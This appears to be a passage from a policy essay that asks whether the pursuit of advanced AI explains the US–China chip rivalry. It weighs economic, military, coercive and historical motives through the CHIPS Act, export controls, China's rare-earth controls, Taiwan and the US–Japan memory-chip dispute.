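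Sargent and colleagues list the concerns that led to the law. The US share of the world's chipmaking capacity had fallen from about 36% in 1990 to about 10% in 2020, while China was spending heavily to build its own industry. Members of Congress worried about relying on East Asia, about another shortage like the one in 2021, and about whether the country could supply its armed forces. They also wanted well-paid jobs, and chips that kept getting better and cheaper. All of these concerns would make sense without AI, which appears in the guide mainly as one of several technologies that need chips. Congress had authorised the factory programme in January 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

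The car-chip shortage explains less of the CHIPS Act than the law's supporters implied. The Commerce Department cited the shortage when it pressed Congress for money, but Congress reserved only $2 billion of the $39 billion for older chips, which CSIS's *A Look at the CHIPS-Related Portions of CHIPS+* describes as critical to the car and defence industries. Makers of older chips could also compete for the rest, but Congress would probably have reserved more for them if it had cared mainly about car plants. It also wanted advanced factories, which could serve phone makers, the armed forces and AI developers.

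### Countries with less AI at stake

Governments with smaller AI programmes have also backed large chip subsidies, which would be surprising if the main motive were advanced AI. The European Union's Chips Act aims to raise more than €43 billion, according to *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (2026). Japan announced three programmes worth about $15 billion in 2020 and 2021. India committed $17.5 billion in 2021, although it had almost no chip industry to protect. South Korea spent more than China relative to the size of its economy.

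Goldberg and colleagues looked for the stated goals of 58 chip policies around the world from 2010 to 2022. A policy could have several:

| Stated goal | Policies |
|---|---|
| Economic growth and development | 38 |
| International competitiveness | 23 |
| Resilience | 10 |
| National security | 6 |
| Green economy | 4 |
| Pandemic support | 3 |

National security does not appear as a goal until 2018. The researchers had no separate category for AI, although their list of major policies includes a $1 billion South Korean AI strategy from 2019. A government that wanted chips for AI might therefore be counted under growth, which includes technological development. Governments also have reasons to state a respectable goal in public. Still, it would be surprising if advanced AI had been the main motive for most of these policies and so little of that showed in how governments explained them.

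### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

China has used similar methods in industries where AI can't be the reason. It subsidised buyers of electric cars from 2009 to 2022, and for several years it paid only if the battery came from an approved maker, which in practice favoured Chinese companies. State banks and local governments helped finance solar and battery factories. The cost of solar panels falls by about a fifth with each doubling of output, so early support gives producers the same kind of advantage as it does in chips. China now accounts for more than 80% of the world's capacity at each main stage of solar panel production.

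Washington also responded similarly across these industries. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, solar cells, batteries and chips, raising the rate to 100% for electric cars and 50% for solar cells and chips. In December 2024 it opened a trade investigation into China's older chips, which are used in products such as washing machines. A government whose main concern was Chinese AI would have little reason to investigate these chips. A year later the Trump administration found China's practices unfair, but set the resulting tariff at zero until June 2027.

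The United States has used export controls to limit China's purchases of chipmaking machines, but it has made no comparable effort to stop China from buying the machines that make solar panels or batteries. For chips, Washington has been willing to give up export sales as well as to tax imports. The wish for a large, well-paid industry does not by itself explain why it would give up those sales.

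Countries sometimes restrict exports to protect a commercial lead. In 2025 China began requiring licences to export some battery-making technology, in which its companies lead the world.

### The case for selling to China

Some people in American industry and government think the chip controls are bad economics because a company that can't sell in China has less money for research and loses customers to Chinese competitors. Nvidia stands to lose more than most because its software, CUDA, is part of what it sells. Developers who wrote programs for CUDA need time and money to move to another company's chips, and the more people use CUDA, the more tools and trained engineers there are. Economists call this a network externality. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* argues that markets produce too little of such goods on their own, and that well-designed subsidies can correct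 this rather than distort the market.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued to President Trump in 2025 that it was better for America if China depended on American-designed chips than if it had none. The government had blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker AI chip that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier limits. *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), a Phenomenal World essay critical of both governments, says it took Huang's personal lobbying to reverse the decision. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning American chips and the software and models that run on them.

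Phenomenal World describes David Sacks as the leader of the officials who thought the export controls did little to stop China and cost American companies money. Lisa Su, chief executive of AMD, agreed that the government should control the most advanced chips, but said there was also an opportunity to spread American AI technology around the world. The Trump administration later licensed sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200.

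Customers may go elsewhere if they know a seller wants to make them dependent. According to Phenomenal World, Lutnick's remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20, and within weeks China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also has billions of dollars at stake in the argument. Its lobbying is good evidence of what Nvidia wants, but it is evidence of the government's motives only to the extent that officials found the argument convincing on its merits.

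This commercial case also depends on AI. Lutnick and Sacks had an economic aim, which was for American companies to dominate the market for AI chips and software, but that market would be worth little if few people wanted AI.

### Security as a cover for economic power

Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips*, argues that American politicians talk vaguely about national security but want to protect an American-led economic order from Chinese competition. On this view, Washington accepts losing some chip sales now because a self-sufficient Chinese industry would cost American companies far more later. This would explain the limits on chipmaking equipment especially well, because they make it harder for Chinese competitors to grow.

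Some evidence suggests that the motives are mainly economic. Wilkins quotes a 2025 Congressional Research Service report that traces American policy since 2018 to worries about China's plans for a self-sufficient chip industry. China had already overtaken the United States in chip exports in 2014, although it still imported far more chips than it exported, according to Hah's *Security and Supremacy*. Hah argues that each country, in trying to secure its own supply, ends up competing for the other's market share, even if neither intended to.

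Phenomenal World also argues that after Congress rejected much of President Biden's social programme, competition with China became a way to win votes for large public spending. This domestic reason may help to explain why the CHIPS Act passed when it did.

The critics' explanation is hard to test because it fits almost anything Washington does. They can read a ban on chip sales as an attempt to hold back a competitor, and approval of sales as an attempt to win markets for American companies. Some of Wilkins's own evidence also concerns AI. The same congressional report says Washington wanted to keep its lead in "computing and AI applications", and Senator Chuck Schumer said that limiting China's access to chips was the best way to curb its AI ambitions. Protecting American economic power may be one reason for the controls, but these officials also seem to think that power is worth protecting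 largely because of AI.

### When the money comes from AI

AI has accounted for much of the chip industry's growth since 2023, which makes the economic explanation harder to separate from the AI one. Worldwide chip sales reached $517.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 24.1% from the previous quarter (Chen, *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter*, 2026). September sales were $172.6 billion, compared with $69.9 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%*, 2026). Sales for the year had already passed $1 trillion by the end of August (Evertiq, *Global chip sales top $1 trillion in first eight months of 2026*, 2026). Another quarter like the third would take the year's total well past the $1.5 trillion the industry had forecast.

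AI servers are the main reason for the boom in chip sales, according to 凤凰网's *刷新历史纪录！全球芯片Q3销售额破3.47万亿元* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. SK Hynix and Micron have sold all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) they can make in 2026, and some customers are reserving supplies for 2027 and 2028. Memory makers have moved factory capacity to AI products, so ordinary memory is scarce too. The article cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that supply in 2026 falls short of demand by 5.1% for HBM and 4.9% for DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. Both gaps are the widest since 2011. Part of the rise in sales therefore comes from higher prices rather than more chips.

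A government that subsidises an HBM factory in 2026 may just want jobs and exports, but it can expect them only because other people want AI. Without that demand, the subsidy would make little sense, so AI counts as its driver even if the government has no plans to build advanced AI itself. South Korea, home to two of the three HBM makers, can profit from the AI race without winning it. By contrast, a government that builds ordinary memory plants because AI companies have bought up the supply is reacting to AI, but it wants the memory for its phone and car makers.

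The AI boom can't explain the CHIPS Act or the Japanese and Indian programmes of 2020 and 2021, because governments planned them when phones and computers still accounted for most of the world's chip sales.

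## The case that the motives are military strength and the power to cut rivals off

Fear of China's armed forces would easily explain why Washington gives up chip sales to China, a choice that is hard to explain by economic motives. Almost every modern weapon contains chips, and the computers that engineers use to design weapons contain many more.

A separate argument is that controlling a chokepoint lets a government threaten to cut a rival off, whether the rival uses the goods in missiles or household appliances. Officials tend to present both arguments as matters of national security, but the two can call for opposite policies. A government that fears a rival's weapons should stop selling the parts permanently, while one that wants leverage should keep selling, because it can't threaten to cut off a customer that has already lost its supply.

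### Which weapons need new chips

Most weapons run on old chips. The Javelin anti-tank missile, which the US Army has used since 1996, contains more than 200 chips, President Biden said when he visited the factory in 2022. Armed forces keep weapons for decades, and they prefer chips that have survived years of heat and shock tests to faster ones that haven't. Radar depends more on amplifiers made from gallium compounds than on tiny transistors. Chris Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, told the news site Domino Theory that many older chips still take very specific knowledge to make. He gave the example of chips for sensors and communications, which go into both civilian and military equipment.

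New chips matter more in the computers that design and test weapons. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford thesis (Kot, 2025), quotes the US Commerce Department's claim that China's armed forces have used supercomputers to improve calculations for nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles and other systems. The US and China halted their nuclear test programmes in the 1990s and turned to simulations to check their warheads.

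Simulation needs far fewer chips than AI does, though. In 1993 the fastest computer on record, at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, did about 60 billion calculations a second. One Nvidia H200 does more than 30 trillion at the same precision, so a single chip outperforms the machines American scientists used to design nearly all of their country's warheads. Predicting how warheads age takes much more computing, but El Capitan, the largest American supercomputer for this work, has only about 44,000 processors. Amodei expected the most advanced AI to need millions. Export controls might keep millions of chips out of China, but they have little chance of keeping out a few tens of thousands, which China could smuggle in or make itself.

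Simulating a nuclear explosion also generally takes 64-bit numbers, while AI models work well with 8 bits or fewer. Nvidia's B300 is much faster than the H200 at AI but much slower at 64-bit work. A government whose main aim was to hold back China's nuclear weapons designers would therefore worry about different chips from the ones AI companies are now waiting to buy.

Codebreaking is an even weaker reason to want the newest chips. In 1998 campaigners for stronger encryption built a machine that found a 56-bit key, one of about 72 quadrillion possibilities, in 56 hours. A modern 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, and one ten times faster would still need about a trillion. Spies do better by guessing weak passwords or finding flaws in the software around the cipher,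 and AI can help find those flaws.

Surveillance is a closer match for AI chips, because a city's cameras record far more video than people can watch. Kot counts 76 Chinese organisations under American export restrictions on human rights grounds in March 2025, up from none in May 2019. Several are face-recognition companies that helped the Chinese government watch people in Xinjiang. But face recognition is a narrower kind of AI that worked well years before ChatGPT.

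AI also gives armed forces a reason to want new chips inside weapons. A drone that has lost its radio link to jamming can still find a tank if it carries a chip that can run target-recognition software. The chip shares a battery with the motors, so it has to be energy-efficient, and chips from newer factories are more efficient. The Chinese military was already buying AI for such purposes in 2020. Kot cites a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of 343 AI contracts that the Chinese military published that year, which included purchases of autonomous vehicles, electronic warfare, target recognition and software that predicts when equipment will break down. Most of these uses need a few modest chips rather than a data centre.

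The military has good reasons to want chips of almost every age, but its reasons for wanting large numbers of the newest chips in particular mostly involve AI.

### When civilian and military buyers look alike

Kot argues that the AI race has intensified partly because Washington has lost confidence that it can tell Chinese civilian buyers from military ones, which it must do to sell to civilians without arming the military. State control over private companies makes the two harder to tell apart, and so does the sharing of people, factories and technology between civilian and military industries. Kot hypothesizes that American controls get stricter as Washington sees more of either.

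Kot tested this by following one case, American controls on China since 1949, and checking whether changes in China's economy came before changes in the controls and appeared in the reasons for them. Kot relied mainly on English-language histories and official documents because the aim was to capture American perceptions. Kot also wrote a program to collect entries from the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods, and used a language model to sort the reasons for each listing.

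For about two decades after China entered the Korean War, the United States banned nearly all trade with it, assuming that anything China gained would end up helping its army. In the 1980s the United States reversed this policy because it wanted a stronger China to balance the Soviet Union. It sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, and eased exports of computers and chipmaking equipment. It didn't need to distinguish civilian buyers from military ones because it was willing to supply both.

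That changed after the Tiananmen killings in 1989 and the collapse of the Soviet Union. Washington stopped selling China arms, but American companies still wanted to sell it computers, and European and Japanese companies would have taken the business if they couldn't. As a compromise, Washington treated civilian and military buyers differently. From 1996, American companies could sell a Chinese civilian buyer a computer rated at up to 7,000 million operations per second without a licence, but the limit for a military buyer was 2,000 million. The distinction lasted a long time, and in 2020, 97.9% of the $22.6 billion worth of American exports to China that were subject to export controls went without a licence.

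By then, Xi Jinping's policy of military-civil fusion had made the distinction between military and civilian buyers harder to defend. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organisations on the Entity List for helping the Chinese military rose from 132 to 712, which was about two-thirds of all Chinese additions. Kot, like Allen, interprets the October 2022 controls as the point when Washington stopped separating the two kinds of buyer and restricted the whole country.

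This history fits the hypothesis, but it can't rule out the simpler explanation that Washington tightened controls because it became more hostile to China. Kot used the strictness of the controls to measure how threatened Washington felt, so the thesis cannot show that the feeling caused the controls. Kot concedes that hostility might lead officials both to tighten controls and to suspect every Chinese company of military ties. The best test would compare two equally hostile periods, one with a clearer line between civilian and military than the other, but Kot doubts that such periods exist. The 1980s also suggest that hostility comes first, since the United States knowingly helped China's armed forces when it saw them as useful. And civilian and military work overlapped less in practice than the policy of fusion might suggest. Less than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies did military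 work in 2016, according to official Chinese figures that Kot cites.

Although the thesis is about an AI race, its explanation would work for any technology with both civilian and military uses, and Washington was already applying the principle to computers in the 1990s. It explains less well why the controls since 2022 have concentrated on the most advanced chips, since missiles and radios also contain many older ones. Miller's explanation, at a forum in 2023, was that "when the U.S. government thinks about chips it thinks about AI". Another reason may be that China makes older chips in huge quantities, so a ban on selling them to China would achieve very little.

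### How a hub becomes a weapon

The argument about coercion owes most to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Their *Weaponised interdependence* (2019) starts with how networks grow. Newcomers usually connect to whoever already has the most connections, because that is where the other users are and where costs are lowest. Over time a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic, and they are hard to replace because many users would have to move to a rival at once. Companies build these hubs to make money, but a government with legal authority over one can use it for other purposes.

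A government can use a network hub on its territory to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could see every inmate. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the government needs laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Most of the world's banks use a Belgian company, SWIFT, to send one another payment instructions. The United States and its European allies together can make SWIFT hand over information or cut off a country's banks. Farrell and Newman thought that the United States could also watch a great deal of foreign internet traffic, but had no domestic law that would let it demand that other countries be shut out of the internet.

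Buyers of ordinary goods with many suppliers can replace one they lose, but buyers of advanced chips can't. Still, a chip cutoff takes longer to hurt than a cutoff from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. A bank that loses access to SWIFT has trouble paying anyone the next morning, whereas a data centre that can't buy more chips can go on using the ones it has. A cutoff would hurt chip factories sooner, because their machines need a steady supply of parts and visits from the maker's engineers.

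Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defined weaponized interdependence as a condition in which a position in a network brings "a bargaining advantage". The American chip controls of 2022 were an odd use of a chokepoint by that standard, because Washington did not offer to lift them in return for anything. They look more like an attempt to deny China a capability than to bargain with it. The commerce secretary's later hope of getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology is much closer to Drezner's idea, because it would keep those developers dependent on American suppliers.

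The theory explains how governments can use chips against one another better than it explains why they started competing for them. Companies located the hubs mostly for commercial reasons. But a government that has seen a rival get cut off has a motive to build its own factories, regardless of what the chips are for, and that motive grows each time a government uses a chokepoint.

### China's rare-earth controls

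China has its own chokepoint in the rare earths, 17 metals with unusual magnetic and optical properties. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. Small amounts of dysprosium or terbium help a magnet keep its strength when hot, which makes the two metals valuable in the motors of missiles, electric cars and factory machines. Chipmakers also use some rare earths as coating materials.

Beijing had used this power before, but quietly. In 2010, shipments to Japan stopped during a dispute over a fishing boat captain, and Beijing denied ordering the halt. Farrell argues that China has since moved from informal pressure to open legal controls, copied partly from the American ones. In April 2025, during a tariff war with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. On 9 October, its commerce ministry (MOFCOM) went much further with *Ministry of Commerce Notice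 2025 No. 61* (2025).

The notice covered goods that had never been in China. A foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export certain magnets, coating materials and parts if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. A motor worth $20,000 would need one if it contained $20 worth of them. Beijing would in principle refuse permits for foreign armed forces, and for any use that might improve a country's military capabilities. Beijing would also have learned from the applications which foreign factories depended on its metals and what they made with them, which resembles the panopticon effect.

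Under one clause, the ministry would decide case by case on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below (a label for advanced processes) or memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on exports for the equipment and materials needed to make those chips. It would also review exports for research on AI with potential military uses case by case. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* noted that these categories are almost identical to those in American controls on China. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, pointed out that the notice also extended restrictions to companies at least half-owned by a listed buyer, as the United States had just done with its own lists.

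The clause is weak evidence that Beijing wanted to slow American AI, because it left room for approval and so was softer on chips and AI than on weapons. A government that mainly wanted to stop its rival's AI would have refused approval, whereas deciding case by case let Beijing reward some buyers and punish others. The notice is also unclear about military AI, which seems to fall under both the clause on case-by-case decisions and the one on refusals. Beijing closely copied American categories, which makes retaliation at least as likely a motive as fear of American AI. Beijing itself cited national security and the dual use of rare earths, which would justify almost any control.

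The United States and China then appeared to bargain, and none of the threats or concessions was specific to AI. President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all Chinese goods, then met Xi in South Korea. China suspended the October controls for a year, before the rules on foreign-made goods were due to take effect. In return, the United States cut its tariffs on China by ten percentage points. China also promised to buy soybeans and other farm products.

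In November 2026, shortly before the suspension was due to expire, China's commerce ministry extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing rules of April 2025 were never part of the truce and still apply, Yam News reported. Later that month, China also extended a pause in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January, but kept a separate ban on selling dual-use goods to the American military, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Beijing seems willing to trade away restrictions on American industry, at least temporarily, but not those on the American military.

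Farrell and Newman argue in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States is learning what it is like to have economic chokepoints used against it. In June 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio complained that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths, according to Farrell's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*. Feffer's opinion article *The Dawn of a New Cold War* (2026) reduces the whole rivalry to Chinese "rocks" against American "chips". This leaves out the two countries' many other disputes, but it shows why both governments now hesitate to use their chokepoints fully, which the race for AI alone would not explain.

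China can weaken its chokepoint by using it, just as America can. After the 2010 dispute, Japan paid for mines and refineries elsewhere, and the share of its rare earths that came from China fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. Japan still got most of its rare earths from China, despite having strong reasons to find other suppliers.

### Taiwan

Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and is also where the United States and China are most likely to fight a war. If chips drove the rivalry, one would expect them to matter a great deal there.

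Many Taiwanese think that the chip factories protect them. Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, called the industry a "silicon shield" in 2021. A war would probably halt production, which would hurt electronics factories in China and the rest of the world, and countries that need the chips have a reason to come to Taiwan's aid. Jared McKinney and Peter Harris, political scientists based in America, suggested the same year that Taiwan should strengthen the shield by threatening to destroy its own chip factories if China invaded. The threat would work only if China's leaders cared about the factories nearly as much as they care about the island.

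Others fear that the factories give China a reason to invade Taiwan. In 2022 Chen Wenling, the chief economist of a Chinese government-linked research centre, said that China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions on China like those on Russia. But Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said that an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of parts, chemicals and software.

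A more worrying possibility is that China would attack Taiwan without expecting to capture anything useful. The more American export controls keep TSMC's best chips out of China, the less China would lose if the factories were destroyed, while American AI companies would lose almost their whole supply. A leader in Beijing who believed that AI would decide the balance of power, and that China was losing, might see some advantage in destroying them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect sabotage of data centres for the same reason. But China would risk a war with the United States and the loss of much of its foreign trade, and there are less risky ways to slow down a competitor.

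The dispute over Taiwan is much older than the island's chip factories. The Communist Party won the Chinese civil war in 1949, the defeated government moved to Taiwan, and Beijing has claimed the island ever since. President Truman sent the US Navy's Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait in 1950. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and again in 1958, the year an American engineer demonstrated the first integrated circuit. TSMC opened in 1987. When China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, it was objecting to a visit to the United States by Taiwan's president and to the island's first direct presidential election. Few people outside the chip industry had heard of TSMC at the time.

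Taiwan also matters militarily because of its location. It sits in the middle of a chain of islands, running from Japan to the Philippines, that Chinese warships have to pass through to reach the open Pacific. General Douglas MacArthur compared it to an unsinkable aircraft carrier in 1950. If TSMC moved every factory to Arizona, Beijing would still want Taiwan, and American admirals would still want to keep Beijing from having it. The move might change how much risk an American president would take to defend the island. Chips can plausibly affect how much each side would sacrifice for Taiwan, and perhaps the timing of a war, but they are not the cause of the dispute.

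The old territorial dispute over Taiwan also helped create the competition over chips, and would have done so even if nobody had ever trained a large language model. Kot lists the Taiwan crisis of 1995 and 1996 among the events that first made Washington worry about Chinese military technology. The danger of war over Taiwan is one of the main reasons American officials want advanced chip factories at home.

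### If AI becomes the main source of military strength

People who see AI as the main motive can reasonably reply to much of this that armed forces have always wanted the technology that wins wars. If that technology is now AI, seeking military strength is largely the same as seeking AI. Williams (2025) makes a broad version of this argument in *Winning the Defining Contest*, written while its author worked at an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Williams expects AI to bring a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology that transforms how countries fight.

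The reply works well for controls on chips for large data centres, where the military motive and the AI motive are probably the same. Nuclear simulation needs too few of these chips to explain an effort to deny China millions of them, and codebreaking gains too little from them. Military planning, intelligence analysis and hacking could use general AI systems on a scale that would justify the effort.

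That argument is weaker for the AI that armed forces have mostly been buying. Software that spots a tank or predicts an engine failure is useful even if it is far less capable than the most advanced AI, and a government could want a lot of it without caring who builds the first system that outperforms people at most work. China also had earlier reasons to want a high-technology army. Kot traces that push to the 1990s, when Jiang Zemin concluded that precision weapons and computers had changed warfare. China's generals would want good chips for those weapons even if AI had proved disappointing.

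The argument about coercion is almost entirely separate from the argument that AI drives the competition. AI makes a chip chokepoint more valuable because a rival has more to lose if it is cut off, but China got tariff relief through its leverage over metals used in electric motors. Even Williams, who calls the struggle over AI and innovation the defining contest of the century, says its aims include economic growth, control over digital systems and protection against biological threats, as well as military power.

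## Whether the chip rivalry began before advanced AI mattered

Most of the evidence suggests that governments were competing over chips before they thought AI mattered, which would mean that the pursuit of advanced AI did not create the rivalry. The United States was in a dispute with Japan over memory chips in 1985, and China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. But some officials were already linking chips to AI in the 1980s, and more were doing so by 2018, so the dates of later measures are weaker evidence that AI did not motivate them.

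### The United States against Japan

Between 1978 and 1986 the American share of the market for DRAM memory chips fell from 70% to 20%, while Japan's rose to about 75%. In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, Irwin (1996) describes how a slump turned this shift into a dispute between the two governments. Computer sales slowed in 1985, the memory market shrank by 60%, and every American company that sold DRAM to other firms left the business except Texas Instruments and Micron.

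Micron, then a tiny company, accused Japanese firms of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. The American chipmakers' association complained separately that its members had 83% of chip sales at home and 55% in Europe but only 11% in Japan. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop the dumping. A secret side letter recorded that the American industry expected foreign companies to have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. When Japan seemed slow to comply, President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

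Irwin's explanation is mostly about domestic politics. The United States had a huge trade deficit, and the administration wanted to look tough to Congress without closing the American market. A third of the industry's jobs were in California, and the chipmakers made good use of the state's representatives.

The Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987) made a military case for supporting American chipmakers. It argued that American forces relied on better technology to beat larger armies, that this technology depended on chips, and that a country could lead in chips only by making them in large volumes. The armed forces bought less than 10% of the world's chips by value, so they could not support such an industry by themselves. The board feared losing supplies in a war and that the Soviet Union would get advanced electronics more easily from other countries. It proposed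 that the Defense Department pay about $200 million a year towards a research consortium, which became Sematech. The Reagan administration at first opposed the idea as improper industrial policy, but Congress approved it, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Tunnel at the End of the Light*.

The argument in the advisers' executive summary does not involve AI, yet members of Congress used much the same reasoning to support the CHIPS Act 35 years later. Such worries continued after the Japanese dispute, and Washington opened dumping cases against Taiwanese and South Korean memory makers in the following years. *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Potomac Institute, 2025) records that in 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications.

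The Japanese case shows that even allies can have serious disputes over chips when AI is not at stake. It is weaker evidence about China, which is a military rival of the United States rather than an ally. The dispute with Japan also helped shape the present contest. The 1986 agreement raised DRAM prices, which helped South Korean companies enter the market, and they are now leading suppliers of memory for AI chips.

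### An earlier race for machine intelligence

Governments were also competing over AI in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. Its engineers built machines with as many as 512 processors working in parallel, according to IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. The project ended in 1992. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts its cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

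In October 1983, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced a programme to develop chips, computer designs and AI software together. Under its plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), much of the software would consist of expert systems, which follow rules collected from human specialists. DARPA wanted to use the results in a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help manage a naval battle. DARPA promised gains in both national security and economic strength. According to War on the Rocks, computing power was already the main limit on progress in AI by then.

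The idea that a country needs better chips to win at AI is more than 40 years old. But the government AI programmes of the 1980s were small compared with the chip trade. Japanese companies reportedly made $1.2 billion in profit from one type of memory chip in 1988, almost three times the total cost of Japan's Fifth Generation project. The US and Japanese governments were fighting over memory chips for ordinary computers, and they would have done so even if neither had funded any AI research.

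An existing rivalry may even have helped to produce an American AI programme, rather than the reverse. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, reports that many veterans of DARPA's programme thought it began because the technology was ready. But DARPA's director also linked it to Reagan's military build-up and to worries in Congress about Japan. DARPA spent an extra $1 billion over ten years without achieving machine intelligence, then turned to high-performance computing.

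### China's plans and America's first restrictions

China has had plans for a chip industry since the 1950s, according to *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy* (2019). The modern push began in June 2014, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the industry and announced a national investment fund, which raised about $21 billion. China Daily reported in *China announces measures to boost IC industry* (2014) that the country was spending more on imported chips ($232.2 billion a year) than on imported oil ($219.6 billion). In the guidelines, the State Council said that relying on imported chips made Chinese industry less competitive and China's information less secure.

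The targets suggest that the planners had mobile devices and communications networks in mind. They wanted China to be close to the world's best at designing chips for both by 2015, as an English translation in The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) shows. East-West Center likewise lists demand from mobile devices among the market changes that the strategy was meant to exploit. Smartphones were the big growth market then, much as AI servers are now.

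Security was also a motive from the start. DigiChina's *Chips for China I* (2022) compares official texts from before and after 2013. In 2011 and 2012, officials valued chips mainly for growth and competitiveness. From September 2013, they also linked chips to national security, as they were worried about protecting information and supplying the armed forces. In July 2014, an article in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, warned that the industry might be facing its last window of opportunity.

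In February 2015 the United States put four Chinese supercomputing bodies on the Entity List. One was the National University of Defense Technology, which had used American processors to build Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. Washington believed that the university's machines were helping China with nuclear explosives, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). Even so, officials said they would review sales to the four case by case, while in the same notice they set a presumption of denial for seven people and businesses that they accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group.

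In June 2019 the US government listed five more Chinese organisations, including the supercomputer maker Sugon, this time with a presumption that export licences would be denied. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019), officials said that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers and that the university had kept buying under another name, using four addresses that were not on the list. They were still worried about weapons and military simulation, and did not give AI as a reason in either notice.

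China announced Made in China 2025, its plan to modernise manufacturing, in May 2015. The plan covered ten groups of industries, from chips and robots to ships and farm machinery. The *Circular of the State Council on Issuing the Made in China 2025* (2015) opens by presenting manufacturing as the backbone of the economy. The best-known targets were for China to supply 40% of its own core components and basic materials by 2020 and 70% by 2025. These targets applied to manufacturing in general, though people often quote them as targets for chips. A more detailed roadmap in September 2015 covered chips and aimed to replace most imports in key industries by 2025.

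In January 2017 President Obama's science advisers warned that China's chip subsidies threatened both the American industry and national security. They advised the government to resist Chinese policies that distorted the market, but mainly they urged American companies to innovate faster. Later that year, the Trump administration's National Security Strategy treated China's economic rise as a military threat for the first time, according to Phenomenal World. The American and Chinese governments therefore had economic and military reasons to compete over chips before Washington cut off any large Chinese company.

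### What ZTE taught Beijing

In April 2018 the United States stopped American companies from selling chips to ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms equipment. ZTE had broken American sanctions by selling equipment to Iran, pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $1.2 billion. Officials then caught it breaking the settlement and lying about it. Without American chips, ZTE could not make its products, and within months it was close to bankruptcy. President Trump lifted the ban after Xi Jinping personally asked him to help the company. Trump would probably not have given up the ban so easily if he had seen it as part of a plan to hold China back in chips.

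The Chinese government took the ZTE episode much more seriously. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* argues that the episode turned chips from one of several economic goals into an urgent matter of national security. In July 2018 the science ministry's newspaper began publishing a list of 35 technologies that foreigners could cut off, seven of them directly related to chips. That November Tan Tieniu, a senior official at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told national leaders that China had to learn from the "disaster". He wanted China to stop relying on imported electronic components, high-end general-purpose chips and basic software.

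China put another $35 billion into its national chip fund in 2019, and local governments set up 15 chip funds worth $25 billion in total. Officials steered support towards products that China could not make for itself, even when other products would have been more profitable. Chinese companies bought so many more chips and machines than they needed that foreign sellers called it "non-market demand". In April 2020 Xi said that China should also make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, to deter others from cutting it off.

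CSIS probably overstates how sudden the change was, since DigiChina found Chinese officials treating chips as a security matter more than four years before the ZTE ban. The ban seems to have made the danger look more urgent. There was already a general worry about foreign technology, but the ban showed that Washington could bring down a large Chinese company in a few months. That would frighten a government whether or not the company worked on AI.

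A senior American official told CSIS that on a scale of one to ten, China's effort to remove American and allied technology from its chip supply was "already an eleven" before the new American controls of October 2022. The official had an interest in saying so, because if China was already trying as hard as it could, the controls could not make it try harder. CSIS defends the controls with roughly the same argument. China later launched a third national chip fund, larger than either of the first two, so it evidently could do more. But the stockpiles and subsidies leave little doubt that its drive for self-reliance was well under way before the controls.

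### How the Huawei rules grew

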